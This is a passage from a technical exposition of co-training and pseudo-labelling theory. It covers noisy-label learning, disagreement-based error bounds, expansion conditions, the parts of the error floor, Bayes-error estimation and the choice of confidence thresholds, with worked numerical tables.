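- A "weakly-useful predictor" h is available for x₁. It labels at least a share ε of the examples positive, and true positives are more common among those examples than overall by at least ε. This ε can be small, as long as it doesn't shrink faster than a polynomial in the size of the input.
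- An efficient algorithm exists that can learn classifiers of f₂'s type to any chosen accuracy even if some of the training labels are wrong at random.

Under these assumptions, h and unlabelled data are enough to learn classifiers of any chosen accuracy. True labels are used only to find h.

### Why the teacher's mistakes look random

Suppose the text model mislabels 30 per cent of the advertisements in each class. Conditional independence means that the photographs of mislabelled bicycles are no different from those of other bicycles. Bicycles in dark hallways, folded bicycles and bicycles against white backdrops all have the wrong label 30 per cent of the time. The photograph model therefore has no pattern of mistakes to learn, and most of the labels are right for each kind of photograph.

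Write η for the share of wrong labels. A student whose true error is e disagrees with the labels in two situations: where it is right and the label is wrong, and where it is wrong and the label is right. Its total disagreement with the labels is

(1−e)η + e(1−η) = η + (1−2η)e

If η is below one half, this is smallest when e is zero, so the classifier that best fits the noisy labels is the correct one. For example, a teacher with an error of 30 per cent can train a nearly perfect student.

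Learning from noisy labels takes more examples. At η = 0.3, a perfect student disagrees with 30 per cent of the labels, and a student with a true error of 5 per cent disagrees with 32 per cent. The gap between them is only 2 percentage points, whereas with correct labels it would be 5. Sampling error falls in proportion to 1/√n, so detecting a gap that is 1−2η times as large takes 1/(1−2η)² times as many examples.

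| Share of wrong labels, η | Data needed, relative to η = 0 |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.6 times |
| 0.2 | 2.8 times |
| 0.3 | 6.25 times |
| 0.4 | 25 times |
| 0.45 | 100 times |
| 0.49 | 2,500 times |

Wang and Zhou use a standard bound with this factor. For a student that chooses among H classifiers, 2 ln(40H)/(t²(1−2η)²) examples are enough to bring its error down to t with 95 per cent probability. With a million classifiers and t = 0.05, that is about 14,000 examples if the labels are correct and 87,500 if η = 0.3. The bound also assumes that the student chooses the classifier that fits the labels best overall, which a large network that memorises individual wrong labels doesn't do.

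Conditional independence also makes an acceptance threshold less risky. The text model's confidence depends only on the text, so the photographs that pass the threshold are still typical of their class, although the balance between classes may change. In self-training, by contrast, the student trains on examples that its own kind of model classifies with high confidence.

### When one class has more wrong labels

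Real teachers rarely mislabel both classes equally often. Let η₁ be the share of bicycles that the teacher mislabels, and η₀ the share of other advertisements that it mislabels. A student that predicts the majority label is correct on both classes only if both rates are below one half. Blum and Mitchell prove that learning is possible under the weaker condition η₁ + η₀ < 1, because the teacher then still labels a larger share of bicycles than of other advertisements as "bicycle".

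For example, suppose that 2,000 of the 10,000 advertisements are for bicycles, and the only teacher is a rule that labels a text "bicycle" if it contains the word "racing". The word occurs in 500 advertisements, of which 300 are for bicycles. The rule misses 1,700 bicycle advertisements and wrongly labels 200 others, so its error is 19 per cent. Answering "not a bicycle" every time would give an error of 20 per cent. The rule has η₁ = 0.85 and η₀ = 0.025, which add up to 0.875, so the theorem still applies.

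A student that followed the majority label would always predict "not a bicycle", because 85 per cent of bicycle photographs have that label. Blum and Mitchell's proof avoids this by changing a random 45 per cent of the "not a bicycle" labels to "bicycle". This makes 47 per cent of the labels wrong in each class, so the symmetric result applies. With so much noise, however, the student needs about 210 times as much data as with correct labels. Moving the cut-off wastes less data: the student predicts "bicycle" for any kind of photograph labelled "bicycle" more than about 9 per cent of the time, midway between 2.5 and 15.

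Both methods need estimates of the two noise rates. If the rates are unknown, Blum and Mitchell suggest trying every possible number of changed labels and comparing the resulting classifiers on a separate test set.

### What agreement between the models proves

The 1998 theorem gives no way to calculate a particular model's error from the data. *PAC Generalization Bounds for Co-training* (Dasgupta, Littman and McAllester, 2001) points out that the theorem also has no apparent connection with the iterative algorithm that Blum and Mitchell ran. The paper proves an error bound that an operator can calculate from how often the two models disagree, without true labels.

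Each model may abstain on some examples, as it does when its confidence is below a threshold. Take the advertisements that the text model labels "bicycle" and on which the photograph model also gives an answer. Let d be the share of them on which the two disagree. The argument has three steps:

1. Let t be the share of these advertisements that really are for bicycles. By conditional independence, the photograph model misclassifies them at its usual error rate for bicycles, e. These mistakes all count as disagreements, so d is at least te, and e is at most d/t.
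2. On the advertisements that are not for bicycles, the photograph model disagrees with the text model more than half of the time. Any surplus of agreements over disagreements must therefore come from real bicycles.
3. That surplus is (1−d) − d = 1−2d, so t is at least 1−2d.

The photograph model's error on bicycles is therefore at most d/(1−2d). With an allowance ξ for sampling error, the bound for each class is

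error ≤ (d + ξ)/(1 − 2d − 2ξ)

and it requires d + ξ to be below one half in every class. Leaving out ξ, a disagreement of 5 per cent limits the error to 5.6 per cent, 10 per cent limits it to 12.5, and 20 per cent limits it to 33.

As in the Gaussian example, both models may have the two classes reversed, and it takes a few true labels to find out.

The allowance ξ can be large, because the theorem covers every pair of models the operator might have chosen after seeing the data. It grows with the number of bits needed to describe the two models. For two linear classifiers with 100 sixteen-bit weights each, reducing ξ to 0.02 takes about 2.8 million advertisements that the text model labels "bicycle". Measuring the disagreement on unlabelled advertisements that were not used in training removes the dependence on description length. With 4,000 of these, ξ is about 0.023, and a measured disagreement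 of 10 per cent limits the error to about 16 per cent.

#### Shared mistakes

The bound fails completely if the models make the same mistakes. With two classes, every disagreement is a mistake by exactly one model. If s is the share of examples that both models get wrong, then

e₁ + e₂ = d + 2s

so the average error of the two models is d/2 + s. Unlabelled data reveal d but not s. Two models that are each wrong on 20 per cent of the advertisements agree completely if their mistakes are identical. Pan and Woodard also acknowledge that agreement may reflect correlated errors when the views are not independent.

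The two models tend to disagree less as co-training proceeds, but this alone does not mean that they are improving. Disagreement falls whenever the photograph model adopts the text model's label, whether the label is correct and removes a mistake or is wrong and leaves both models making the same one.

### Expansion, a weaker condition

Blum and Mitchell represent the unlabelled data as a graph. Each distinct text is a point on the left, each distinct photograph is a point on the right, and each advertisement is a line joining its text to its photograph. If both views are sufficient, all the advertisements in a connected piece of the graph have the same class, so one true label is enough to label the whole piece.

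Conditional independence means that any bicycle text can occur with any bicycle photograph, so with enough data the graph has only two pieces, one per class. Blum and Mitchell thought the assumption somewhat plausible for web pages, since different people usually write a page and the links to it. They added that their theorem makes the assumption look less plausible, because the theorem implies that unlabelled data and a slight hint are enough to solve the problem.

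Balcan, Blum and Yang (2004), in *Co-Training and Expansion*, replace independence with a much weaker condition. They consider only the positive class, and each model either is confident that an example is positive or has no opinion. Let S₁ be the texts on which the text model is confident and S₂ the photographs on which the photograph model is confident. The data expand at rate q if, for every possible S₁ and S₂,

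P(exactly one model is confident) ≥ q × min[P(both are confident), P(neither is confident)]

Each model can learn from the other only through advertisements on which the other alone is confident. The condition ensures that some of these advertisements remain until the models have covered the class.

Each round trains both models on all the examples on which at least one of them was confident. While the models are both confident on a smaller share of the class than the share on which neither is, the growth works as follows:

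1. The examples on which at least one model is confident make up at least 1+q times the share on which both are.
2. Each new model learns to recognise all but a share q/8 of these examples, so both recognise at least a share 1−q/4 of them.
3. The share on which both are confident therefore grows by a factor of at least (1+q)(1−q/4), which is at least 1+q/2.

With q = 0.4, the set on which both models are confident grows by at least 20 per cent per round, so it doubles within about four rounds. Growth slows later. Once both models are confident on more than half of the class, the proof implies that the remaining share is multiplied by at most 1−q/16 each round until it reaches the target error. At q = 0.4, this is a contraction with λ = 0.975, but it applies to missing coverage, not to wrong labels.

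In one of Balcan and colleagues' examples, the texts and photographs fall into clusters, and each text cluster occurs with only three photograph clusters. The views are far from independent, but a label can spread from one cluster to the next over several rounds if the clusters are well connected. When the views are conditionally independent, even a small confident set spreads to nearly the whole class in one round. Their analysis therefore explains why co-training might need repeated rounds.

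Wang and Zhou give an exact condition for an idealised version of co-training in which labels spread between similar examples within each view. If the links within each view never join examples of different classes, co-training labels every example correctly if and only if, in every round until the end, some example has a label in one view but not in the other. If some links join different classes, each newly reached example must also be influenced more by examples of its own class than by those of the other class.

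#### The need for correct confident labels

The expansion theorem requires the models never to be "confident but wrong". Most classifiers can't guarantee this, but a learner can for some simple classes. For instance, if the positive examples fill a rectangle, the smallest rectangle around the positive examples seen so far never includes a negative one.

Balcan and colleagues analyse what happens without it, using an approximate recursion in which a small share of the links between the views join a positive example to a negative one. The table applies their formula to two equally common classes, with an expansion rate of 1. The confident set starts with 1 per cent of the positive class, and 1 per cent of links join different classes. The accuracy figures treat examples without a confident label as negative. All figures are percentages.

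| Round | Positives labelled positive | Negatives labelled positive | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 51 |
| 4 | 15 | 0.3 | 57 |
| 6 | 47 | 1.7 | 73 |
| 8 | 92 | 7 | 93 |
| 9 | 99 | 14 | 93 |
| 10 | 100 | 26 | 87 |
| 12 | 100 | 70 | 65 |

Wrong labels start to appear later than correct ones, but their number also grows exponentially. Once nearly all of the positive class has been labelled, the number of correct labels stops growing while the number of wrong ones continues to rise. Accuracy peaks at about the point where the first two columns add up to 100 per cent. Balcan and colleagues saw the same rise and fall in accuracy in simulations with 5,000 clusters per class in each view, at noise rates of 0.1, 1 and 10 per cent.

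### Students that inherit some of the mistakes

In real pairs of views, the mistakes fall somewhere between independent and identical. A student can reproduce its teacher's mistake only if something in its own view distinguishes the mislabelled examples. The transfer rate r is the share of mistakes for which this is true.

Suppose each model starts with an error of 20 per cent and trains only on the other's labels. The student has enough data to override any mistake that looks random in its own view, and each round adds 1 percentage point of new error. In each round, the student copies none of the teacher's mistakes if r is 0 and all of them, old and new, if r is 1.

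A student could reproduce half of its teacher's mistakes in two cases. In the first, half of every new teacher's mistakes happen to follow a pattern in the student's view. In the second, half of the original mistakes follow a pattern in both views, such as helmets and pumps that appear in the photographs and in the texts, while every other mistake looks random. The table gives each model's error in per cent.

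| Round | None reproduced | A new half each round | The same half each round | All reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 1 | 1 | 11 | 11 | 21 |
| 2 | 1 | 6.5 | 11 | 22 |
| 3 | 1 | 4.3 | 11 | 23 |
| 5 | 1 | 2.6 | 11 | 25 |
| 10 | 1 | 2.0 | 11 | 30 |

The two middle columns are identical after one round, so measuring the transfer rate once can't distinguish them. In the column where the same half persists, both models are wrong on the same tenth of the advertisements and disagree only on the new errors, about 2 per cent of all advertisements. If those disagreements are evenly spread, Dasgupta and colleagues' formula would put the error at about 2 per cent when it is 11 per cent.

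### How different the models must be

Wang and Zhou show that two learning algorithms trained on the same inputs can disagree enough to help each other, even without separate views. For two models with the same error e, their guarantee of improvement in the first round requires an initial disagreement above 1.5e. If the models make mistakes independently, they disagree at a rate of 2e(1−e), which exceeds this threshold only if e is below 25 per cent.

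Wang and Zhou also prove that, for conditionally independent views and starting errors of at most one sixth, their condition can continue to hold until the errors fall to between half and three quarters of their starting values. If both models start at 10 per cent, the limit is 6.25 per cent. Blum and Mitchell's theorem shows that any accuracy is reachable under the same independence assumption, because it uses the randomness of the wrong labels. Wang and Zhou's bound has to hold for any two models, so it treats all of the peer's mistakes as harmful.

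Wang and Zhou used the text of the university web pages from the 1998 experiment to test the effect of disagreement between models. They paired a support vector machine, a classifier that looks for the widest gap between the classes, with either a small neural network or a naive Bayes classifier, which treats words as independent clues. At all three sizes of labelled set, the support vector machine disagreed more with the naive Bayes classifier and improved more when paired with it. The experiment did not hold the partner's accuracy constant, so disagreement may not fully explain the difference in improvement.

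In a separate test with both views and only 12 true labels, disagreement between the models rose for several rounds before it fell. According to Wang and Zhou, this happened because the first models had learned only a small part of the task, and each then learned more from its own view before the exchange of labels made them alike.

### Co-training on real data

Pierce and Cardie (2001), in *Limitations of co-training for natural language learning from large datasets*, tested co-training on finding simple noun phrases, a task that normally needs many labelled examples. Co-training closed 36 per cent of the gap in error between the starting classifiers and classifiers trained on true labels for all the data. But the pseudo-labels got worse as the rounds continued, which prevented further improvement. The course-page experiment of 1998 ran for only 30 rounds on about a thousand pages, so its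 pseudo-labels had less opportunity to get worse.

Du, Ling and Zhou (2010), in *When Does Co-Training Work in Real Data?*, tested co-training on 30 standard data sets that do not come with two natural views. They split the features of each data set at random into two views, and repeated this 20 times. Co-training usually beat training on the labelled data alone on 5 data sets, made no significant difference on 17, and did worse on 8.

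To find out why, they used all the true labels to measure how far the data departed from each of Blum and Mitchell's two assumptions, so lower values are better. The sufficiency measure is the highest error among three classifiers, one for each view and one for both views together. The dependence measure is how much better one view can predict a feature of the other, within a class, than guessing that feature's most common value.

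| Result of co-training | Random splits | Average sufficiency measure | Average dependence measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better | 137 | 0.19 | 0.16 |
| No significant difference | 331 | 0.28 | 0.23 |
| Worse | 132 | 0.28 | 0.30 |

Where co-training did harm, the splits were no less sufficient than where it made no difference, but their views were more dependent on each other. Co-training always helped when the sufficiency measure was below 0.08 and the dependence measure was below 0.22. But all of those splits came from two data sets, so the thresholds may not apply elsewhere. The course pages scored 0.12 for sufficiency and 0.15 for dependence.

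When Du and colleagues searched for the split that minimised the sum of the two measures, the number of data sets on which co-training helped rose from 5 to 13, and the number on which it did harm fell from 8 to 1. But the search used all the true labels, and co-training is unnecessary when those are known. When they repeated the search with only the small labelled sets, co-training helped on 8 data sets and did harm on 5. The dependence measure was close to zero on 28 of the 30 data sets, because a few dozen examples or fewer are not enough to detect dependence. A small labelled set can therefore make views look independent when they are not.

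*Is the medical image segmentation problem solved?* lists correlated views and wrong pseudo-labels among the remaining limitations of co-training for medical scans.

One remedy is to collect some of the true labels during the run. Muslea and colleagues (2001), in *Selective Sampling + Semi-Supervised Learning = Robust Multi-View Learning*, alternate between pseudo-labelling and asking a person to label the most ambiguous examples. They compared this with four semi-supervised methods on 60 text-classification problems, varying how correlated the views were and how often the two views indicated different classes. Their method clearly did best with the same number of true labels. Like any method that looks for ambiguity, it is less likely to find mistakes that both models make confidently.

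## What sets the error floor

When λ is below 1, the error settles at c/(1−λ). This level can be high because of confident mistakes that both models share, ambiguous inputs, a model that is too simple, or a small sample, and each cause needs a different remedy.

### The parts of the floor

Suppose the text model for the bicycle advertisements settles at an error of 11 per cent. The best possible classifier has an error of 0.5 per cent when it uses both the text and the photograph, and 3 per cent when it uses the text alone. The model counts words and ignores their order, and the best classifier of that form has an error of 4 per cent. With unlimited unlabelled advertisements in every round, the same loop would settle at 10 per cent. The differences between these figures are the parts of the error floor.

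| Part of the floor | Points | More unlabelled data | More true labels | More rounds | Better inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes error with both views | 0.5 | no | no | no | yes |
| Seeing only one view | 2.5 | no | no | no | yes |
| Limited form of the model | 1 | no | no | no | sometimes |
| Systematic teacher mistakes | 6 | rarely | yes, on the right examples | no | often |
| Estimation error | 1 | yes | yes | only until the loop settles | sometimes |

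The first two parts add up to the text model's own Bayes error. Co-training cannot remove the second part from the text model, which has no access to the photograph however well it is trained, but combining the two models' predictions can. Removing the third part requires a richer model, which usually needs more training data, so the estimation error may rise.

Systematic mistakes are the hardest to recognise, and more unlabelled data doesn't correct them. If the teacher classifies most accessories as bicycles, adding 10,000 unlabelled advertisements adds about 1,000 accessories with mostly wrong pseudo-labels, and the student learns the same mistake from a larger sample. A few hundred true labels would help if they included plenty of accessories, but not if they were all for advertisements that the model already classifies correctly. Another view of the data also helps if the mistakes look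 random in it.

### Counting the Bayes error once

The recursion goes wrong if c contains the whole Bayes error. Take λ = 0.8 and a Bayes error of 0.05, with nothing else added. The recursion is then

e(k+1) = 0.8e(k) + 0.05

and it settles at 0.05/0.2 = 0.25. A loop that started at 0.20 would get worse. Even a teacher that had already reached the Bayes error would apparently produce a student with an error of 0.09. But ambiguous inputs do not become more ambiguous when a model retrains. The error they cause is the same in every round, so adding it afresh each time counts it repeatedly.

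The remedy is to apply the recursion to the excess error x, the part above the Bayes error. If each round adds 0.002 of new excess error,

x(k+1) = 0.8x(k) + 0.002

The excess error settles at 0.002/0.2 = 0.01 and the total error at 0.06. If the total error starts at 0.20, it falls to 0.172 after one round, 0.150 after two and 0.075 after ten.

The same loop can also be written in terms of the total, or raw, error. Substituting x = e − 0.05 gives

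e(k+1) = 0.8e(k) + 0.012

where 0.012 is the new error of 0.002 plus (1−λ) times the Bayes error. A raw recursion can therefore be correct, but only a share 1−λ of the Bayes error belongs in c.

The co-training recursion with a transfer rate r can count the Bayes error twice. It sets the student's error to re + b, where e is the teacher's error and b is the error the student would make with perfect labels. If some inputs are ambiguous, both e and b include the Bayes error. Applying r only to the teacher's excess error, the part above the Bayes error, avoids the double counting.

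### What the convergence theorems measure

Pan and Woodard state their co-training theorem in terms of raw error, and their c_min includes the Bayes error of the two views combined. With the λ they claim, this makes the floor too high when that Bayes error is large.

Using the Bayes error of the combined views can also make the predicted floor too low, because the theorem tracks two models that each see only one view. The formal definition of a sufficient view allows that view a small error of its own. Suppose the Bayes error is 0.5 per cent for both views together and 3 per cent for the text alone. With λ = 0.6, the recursion settles at 0.005/(1 − 0.6) = 1.25 per cent, which no text classifier can reach.

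Kumar and colleagues' bound for shifting data is also stated in terms of raw error. It adds the best classifier's loss in every round, which leaves the upper bound valid but makes it looser. In Wei and colleagues' expansion theorem, every input has one true class, so raw and excess error are the same.

Results for Gaussian classes support the excess form most directly. Frei and colleagues show that the excess error is at most a constant times the squared sine of the angle between the current direction and the best one. The floor of their recursion depends on the batch size, step size and dimension, and does not include the Bayes error.

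A fourth kind of theorem measures how far the error is above some other reference level. Min, Ge and Tai (2022), in *Why the pseudo label based semi-supervised learning algorithm is effective?*, prove that this gap shrinks for a neural network. Their reference level is their guaranteed upper bound on the error of the same network trained on true labels for all the data. They tested the result on CIFAR-10, with the ten classes merged into two. The reference level was 12.8 per cent at 95 per cent confidence, of which 8.9 points reflect how well the network fits correctly labelled data and 3.9 are an allowance for sampling.

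The first classifier had an error of 18.3 per cent. The formula limits the error after one round to 16.6 per cent, a contraction factor of 0.69 for the distance from the reference level of 12.8 per cent. If the formula is applied repeatedly with the same amount of data, this limit levels off at about 14.9 per cent, because the data needed for a given contraction factor grow with the inverse square of the remaining distance.

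Two features of the analysis make even these figures optimistic. First, Min and colleagues expanded 50,000 photographs to 200,000 by cropping and similar changes, and counted them all as separate examples. Counting only the original 50,000 would double the sampling allowance. Second, they assume that the network can ignore a limited share of random labels, and they count the teacher's mistakes towards that share. This effectively sets the systematic part of the floor to zero, which is why the error in their theorem reaches the reference level in a single round when unlabelled data are unlimited.

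### Sampling error in the Gaussian example

The floor can be calculated exactly for the two Gaussian classes. With unlimited data, a teacher with direction β, at an angle θ to the best direction, produces a student with direction (2Φ(a)−1)v + 2φ(a)β, where a = m cos θ and m is the distance from each class centre to the midpoint.

Now let each round use n new examples in d dimensions:

1. The noise in each example has a variance of 1 in every direction. Averaging n examples reduces this to 1/n.
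2. Over d directions, the squared length of the remaining noise is about d/n. Its length is therefore about √(d/n), and almost all of it is at right angles to both v and β.
3. The new direction also has a component of 2φ(a) sin θ at right angles to v, which it inherits from the teacher. The sampling noise is unrelated to the teacher, so the squares of the two lengths add.
4. Dividing the total sideways length by the length along v gives the tangent of the new angle.

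The result is

tan θ(new) = √(4φ(a)² sin²θ + d/n) / (m(2Φ(a)−1) + 2φ(a) cos θ)

Oymak and Gulcu prove the same formula for the limit in which n and d grow in proportion.

The error reaches its floor when the student's angle equals its teacher's. Take m = 1.5, d = 100 and n = 1,000, so that √(d/n) = 0.316. A teacher with the best direction, θ = 0, produces a student with tan θ = 0.316/1.559, so its angle is 11.5 degrees. The next student's angle is 11.7 degrees, and the angle then stays there. This gives a = m cos θ = 1.5 × 0.979 = 1.469 and an error of Φ(−1.469), or about 7.1 per cent, compared with a Bayes error of 6.7 per cent.

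For small angles, the calculation reduces to the linear recursion, in which each round multiplies tan²θ by about 0.028 and adds 0.041. The excess error is roughly proportional to tan²θ. Because the multiplier λ is so small, nearly all of the floor comes from the latest round's sampling error, which further rounds cannot reduce. Ten times as many examples per round cuts the excess error from 0.4 to 0.04 percentage points.

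The same sample is far less useful when the classes overlap heavily. With m = 0.33 and the same d and n, the loop settles at an error of 42.6 per cent, against a Bayes error of 36.9 per cent. A first classifier with an error of 40 per cent would get worse until it reached the same 42.6 per cent. With fewer than about seven examples per dimension in each round, the loop would drift to random guessing.

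This loop discards each batch after using it. A student that changes only slightly each round averages over many batches and can reach a lower error floor, as in the analyses by Frei and colleagues and by Takahashi, but it needs more rounds.

### Fresh and reused examples

Unlabelled data is limited in practice, so using fresh examples in every round means dividing the data among the rounds. The table applies the formula to a total of 10,000 unlabelled examples, with m = 1.5, d = 100 and a first teacher whose error is 22.7 per cent.

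| Rounds | Examples per round | Final error, per cent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 8.8 |
| 3 | 3,333 | 6.8 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 7.1 |
| 50 | 200 | 8.7 |

One round leaves too much of the first teacher's error in place, and fifty rounds leave too few examples in each.

The formula does not apply when the same pool is labelled again in every round, because the teacher has already learned from the noise in the examples it is about to label. Most operators work this way, and it seems to avoid the trade-off. The teacher's direction is an average that includes each of those examples multiplied by its old pseudo-label. When the teacher scores an example again, that example's contribution to the average pushes the score towards its old label. This push is about d/n before rescaling. In 100 dimensions, it is about 0.06 standard deviations of the noise with 1,000 examples and about 0.6 with 100.

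When a loop reuses the same unlabelled pool, wrong labels near the boundary tend to persist. The sampling error also points in a similar direction from round to round, so its square can't simply be added to the square of the inherited error. Oymak and Gulcu plot theoretical predictions for fresh batches but rely on simulation for their other iterative version. Frei and colleagues also use a fresh batch for every step. He, Yan and Tan divide their unlabelled data so that each round gets a fresh batch, partly because they expect a model to overfit wrong pseudo-labels less when it doesn't see all the data every round. A floor calculated from any of these theorems may not hold for a loop that reuses its pool.

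Pseudo-labels also depend on the true labels that trained the first teacher. In *How Does Pseudo-Labeling Affect the Generalization Error of the Semi-Supervised Gibbs Algorithm?*, He, Aminian and colleagues (2022) analyse how this affects a single round of pseudo-labelling. They measure the gap between a model's loss on new data and its loss on the labelled training data. When the task is to estimate a mean, adding unlabelled data reduces this gap at first, but the gap levels off above what a fully labelled data set of the same size would give. The difference depends on the covariance between the labelled and pseudo-labelled examples. The gap measures overfitting, so it does not translate directly into an error rate.

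### How much unlabelled data can add

The loop cannot extract more information than its data contain, and several theorems limit how much that is. For two Gaussian classes, Țifrea, Yüce and colleagues (2023), in *Can semi-supervised learning use all the data effectively?*, derive the best excess error that any method can guarantee. With n_L labelled and n_U unlabelled examples, and enough of both to find the two classes and name them, it is proportional to

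e^(−m²/2) × d / (m·n_L + m³·n_U)

ignoring logarithmic factors. One true label counts for as much as 1/m² unlabelled examples, which is nine when m = 0.33. As the overlap grows, unlabelled examples lose value faster than labelled ones.

The sum in the denominator is at most twice its larger term, so a method can achieve the best possible rate by learning from only the more informative kind of data. If that is the unlabelled kind, the method uses the true labels only to name the classes. Using both kinds fully can improve the error only by a constant factor, though that factor can matter in practice. Țifrea and colleagues averaged a classifier trained on true labels with one found by clustering, and the average beat both in simulations with 20 labelled and 2,000 unlabelled examples. It could also beat both on real data, as could self-training. The gains in the simulations were largest when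 the two kinds of data were about equally informative.

The averaging loop comes close to this limit. When m is small, its excess error is proportional to d/(mn), and it needs on the order of 1/m² rounds of n fresh examples. In terms of the total number of examples N, the excess error is therefore proportional to d/(m³N), the same rate as in the lower bound for unlabelled data. Frei and colleagues give a weaker guarantee, with about d/ε² examples needed to come within ε of the Bayes error, so halving the excess error takes four times as much data. They point out that clustering methods designed for Gaussian classes need only about d/ε examples, so halving it takes twice as much.

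*Asymptotic Bayes risk for Gaussian mixture in a semi-supervised setting* (Lelarge and Miolane, 2019) calculates the exact gap in error between the best methods with and without unlabelled data, for Gaussian classes in many dimensions. The result is a benchmark for any pseudo-labelling loop on such data.

#### When the inputs reveal nothing about the labels

Gaussian classes are a favourable case because the positions of the clusters show where the boundary belongs. In one of the worst cases that Țifrea and colleagues review, the inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the class changes at an unknown point. With 100 randomly placed true labels, the nearest ones on either side of that point are about 0.02 apart. Unlabelled inputs are spread evenly across this gap wherever the change is, so it cannot be located even with an unlimited number of them. A loop can label every input in the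 gap with high confidence, but where it places the boundary within the gap is still a guess.

*Relatively Smart* (2026), a paper on learning theory, sums up a long series of such results as showing that unlabelled data do not improve the best guarantee that holds for all distributions, but can help enormously for particular input distributions, or when the inputs and labels are known to be related. How far unlabelled data can reduce the need for true labels is still an open question in the setting of its sequel, *Relatively Smart II* (2026), which raises the possibility that any such reduction would require a much more complicated learning procedure.

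The common assumption that examples in the same cluster tend to have the same label helps only inside the clusters. *High-dimensional Semi-supervised Classification via the Fermat Distance* (2026) cites a 2007 proof by Rigollet that extra unlabelled data cannot reduce the error outside them, because the assumption does not cover those inputs. Only true labels or better inputs could therefore reduce the error on scattered advertisements that resemble no others.

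A similar result holds for estimating parameters. *A Unified Framework for Semiparametrically Efficient Semi-Supervised Learning* (2025) proves that unlabelled data cannot improve an efficient estimator of a "well-specified" parameter, roughly one that depends only on how the label is related to the input. The direction v in the Gaussian example is different because it also determines where the inputs lie.

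### Estimating the Bayes error

An operator needs an estimate of the Bayes error to know how much of a floor is avoidable. With two classes, the best classifier is wrong with probability min(p, 1−p) on an input that belongs to the positive class with probability p. The Bayes error is the average of this error probability over all inputs. Each "frame for sale" advertisement has p = 0.7, so its value in the average is 0.3.

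The probabilities are unknown, but several people can label each example, and the share who choose the positive class can be used as an estimate of p. With few annotators, the resulting estimate of the error floor is too low on average. If three people label a frame advertisement and each independently answers "bicycle" with probability 0.7, they split two to one 63 per cent of the time. The example's estimated contribution is one third when they split and zero when they agree, so it averages 0.21, while the true value is 0.3. With one annotator, the estimated contribution is always zero.

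*Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration* (Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) proves that this bias shrinks quickly when most inputs are clearly in one class. For 10,000 CIFAR-10 photographs of animals and other subjects, with about 50 labels each, the paper's upper bound on the bias is 0.28 percentage points, compared with 56 for an earlier bound. But the best network in the comparison had an error of only 0.05 per cent on this task, so the bias could still be several times larger than the optimal error being estimated.

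Annotators must also work from the same input as the classifier. The annotators who supplied the 50 labels looked at shrunken photographs, whereas the original labels in effect described the images before shrinking. The resulting estimate of the Bayes error was higher than the network's error of 0.05 per cent, though no classifier can beat the Bayes error except by luck on a finite test set. Having too few annotators could not explain this, because it can only bias the estimate downwards. If annotators see both the text and the photograph but the model receives only the text, the estimate of the text model's Bayes error will be too low.

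Ushio and colleagues correct distorted probabilities with isotonic calibration, which sorts the examples by estimated probability and fits the closest non-decreasing sequence to their trusted labels, one per example. If the original order is right, the resulting estimate converges to the true Bayes error. Good calibration alone does not guarantee an accurate estimate. A model that gives every input a probability of 0.5 is perfectly calibrated when the classes are equally common, but it implies a Bayes error of 50 per cent even if the classes are completely separate. The trusted labels cannot be pseudo-labels, because calibrating a model against its own predictions would only confirm them.

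Another shortcut is to train a classifier on every true label available and treat its error as the Bayes error. Țifrea and colleagues do this with linear classifiers for their real data sets. Their estimate includes any error caused by restricting the classifier to a linear form, so it cannot be used to separate the first three parts of the floor.

#### Noisy test labels

Random mistakes in the test labels raise the apparent floor. If a share ν of the labels in a two-class test set is flipped at random, a classifier with a true error of e has a measured error of

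ν + (1−2ν)e

With 5 per cent of labels flipped, the Gaussian loop's floor of 7.1 per cent appears as 11.4 per cent, and the Bayes error of 6.7 per cent appears as 11.0 per cent. Comparing the measured 11.4 with a clean estimate of 6.7 would suggest 4.7 percentage points of avoidable error, when only 0.4 points are avoidable.

Researchers can use the same effect to test estimators of the Bayes error, by adding known amounts of label noise and checking whether the estimate rises as it should. Ushio and colleagues applied such a test, called FeeBee, to six data sets, including the scores and decisions for 32,829 conference submissions. Isotonic calibration and Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve, were among the most reliable methods on most of the data sets. On the CIFAR-10 photographs, both scored about 0.003, compared with 0.024 for beta calibration (lower is better).

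Systematic mistakes in the test labels can be more misleading, because they may match the model's own. In the example of the spreading accessory mistake, suppose the annotators also count every accessory as a bicycle. Over three rounds, the teacher's true error rises from 20 to 21 to 22 per cent, but its error measured against these test labels falls from 18 to 15 to 13 per cent.

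## Choosing which pseudo-labels to accept and how many true labels to keep

Even when the data and model are fixed, an operator still controls the rule for accepting pseudo-labels and the weight of the true labels in training, both of which affect the error floor.

### Label accuracy against coverage

On the bicycle advertisements, the first teacher was wrong on 8 per cent of the 4,000 it labelled confidently and on 28 per cent of the other 6,000. Weighted by coverage, its overall error was 0.4 × 8 + 0.6 × 28 = 20 per cent. A higher confidence threshold gives the student more accurate labels, but for fewer advertisements.

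Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *MTSSL*, prove that with two Gaussian classes, raising the threshold reduces the number of both correct and wrong pseudo-labels. The table shows this for the earlier example with m = 1.5, assuming a teacher that already has the best direction and accurate confidences. The last column covers only the labels that each row adds to the row above.

| Threshold | Coverage, per cent | Wrong among all accepted, per cent | Wrong among those added, per cent |
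|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 49 | 0.2 | – |
| 0.95 | 70 | 0.9 | 2.5 |
| 0.90 | 79 | 1.6 | 7 |
| 0.80 | 88 | 2.8 | 14 |
| 0.50 | 100 | 6.7 | 34 |

Lowering the threshold from 0.95 to 0.80 raises the overall share of wrong labels by only 2 percentage points, but about 11 per cent of the added labels are wrong.

Liu and colleagues argue that a strict threshold and a loose one can have the same effect on training, because the strict one accepts too few correct labels and the loose one accepts too many wrong ones. In some of their runs, the accuracy curves for widely different thresholds almost coincide. They therefore learn the threshold during training. Minimising the training loss alone would push the threshold above 1, because rejecting every example makes the loss on pseudo-labels zero. To prevent this, they add a penalty for thresholds close to 1.

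### Why confident examples teach little

Accurate labels can still make a poor training set. Take the Gaussian teacher at 60 degrees to the best direction, with an error of 22.7 per cent. If the student averages all the pseudo-labelled inputs, its error is 8.7 per cent. Now let it use only inputs that the teacher labels with a confidence of at least 0.9, which means inputs at a distance of at least t = 1.465 from the teacher's boundary. The student's new direction is

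(Φ(a−t) − Φ(−a−t))v + (φ(a−t) + φ(a+t))β

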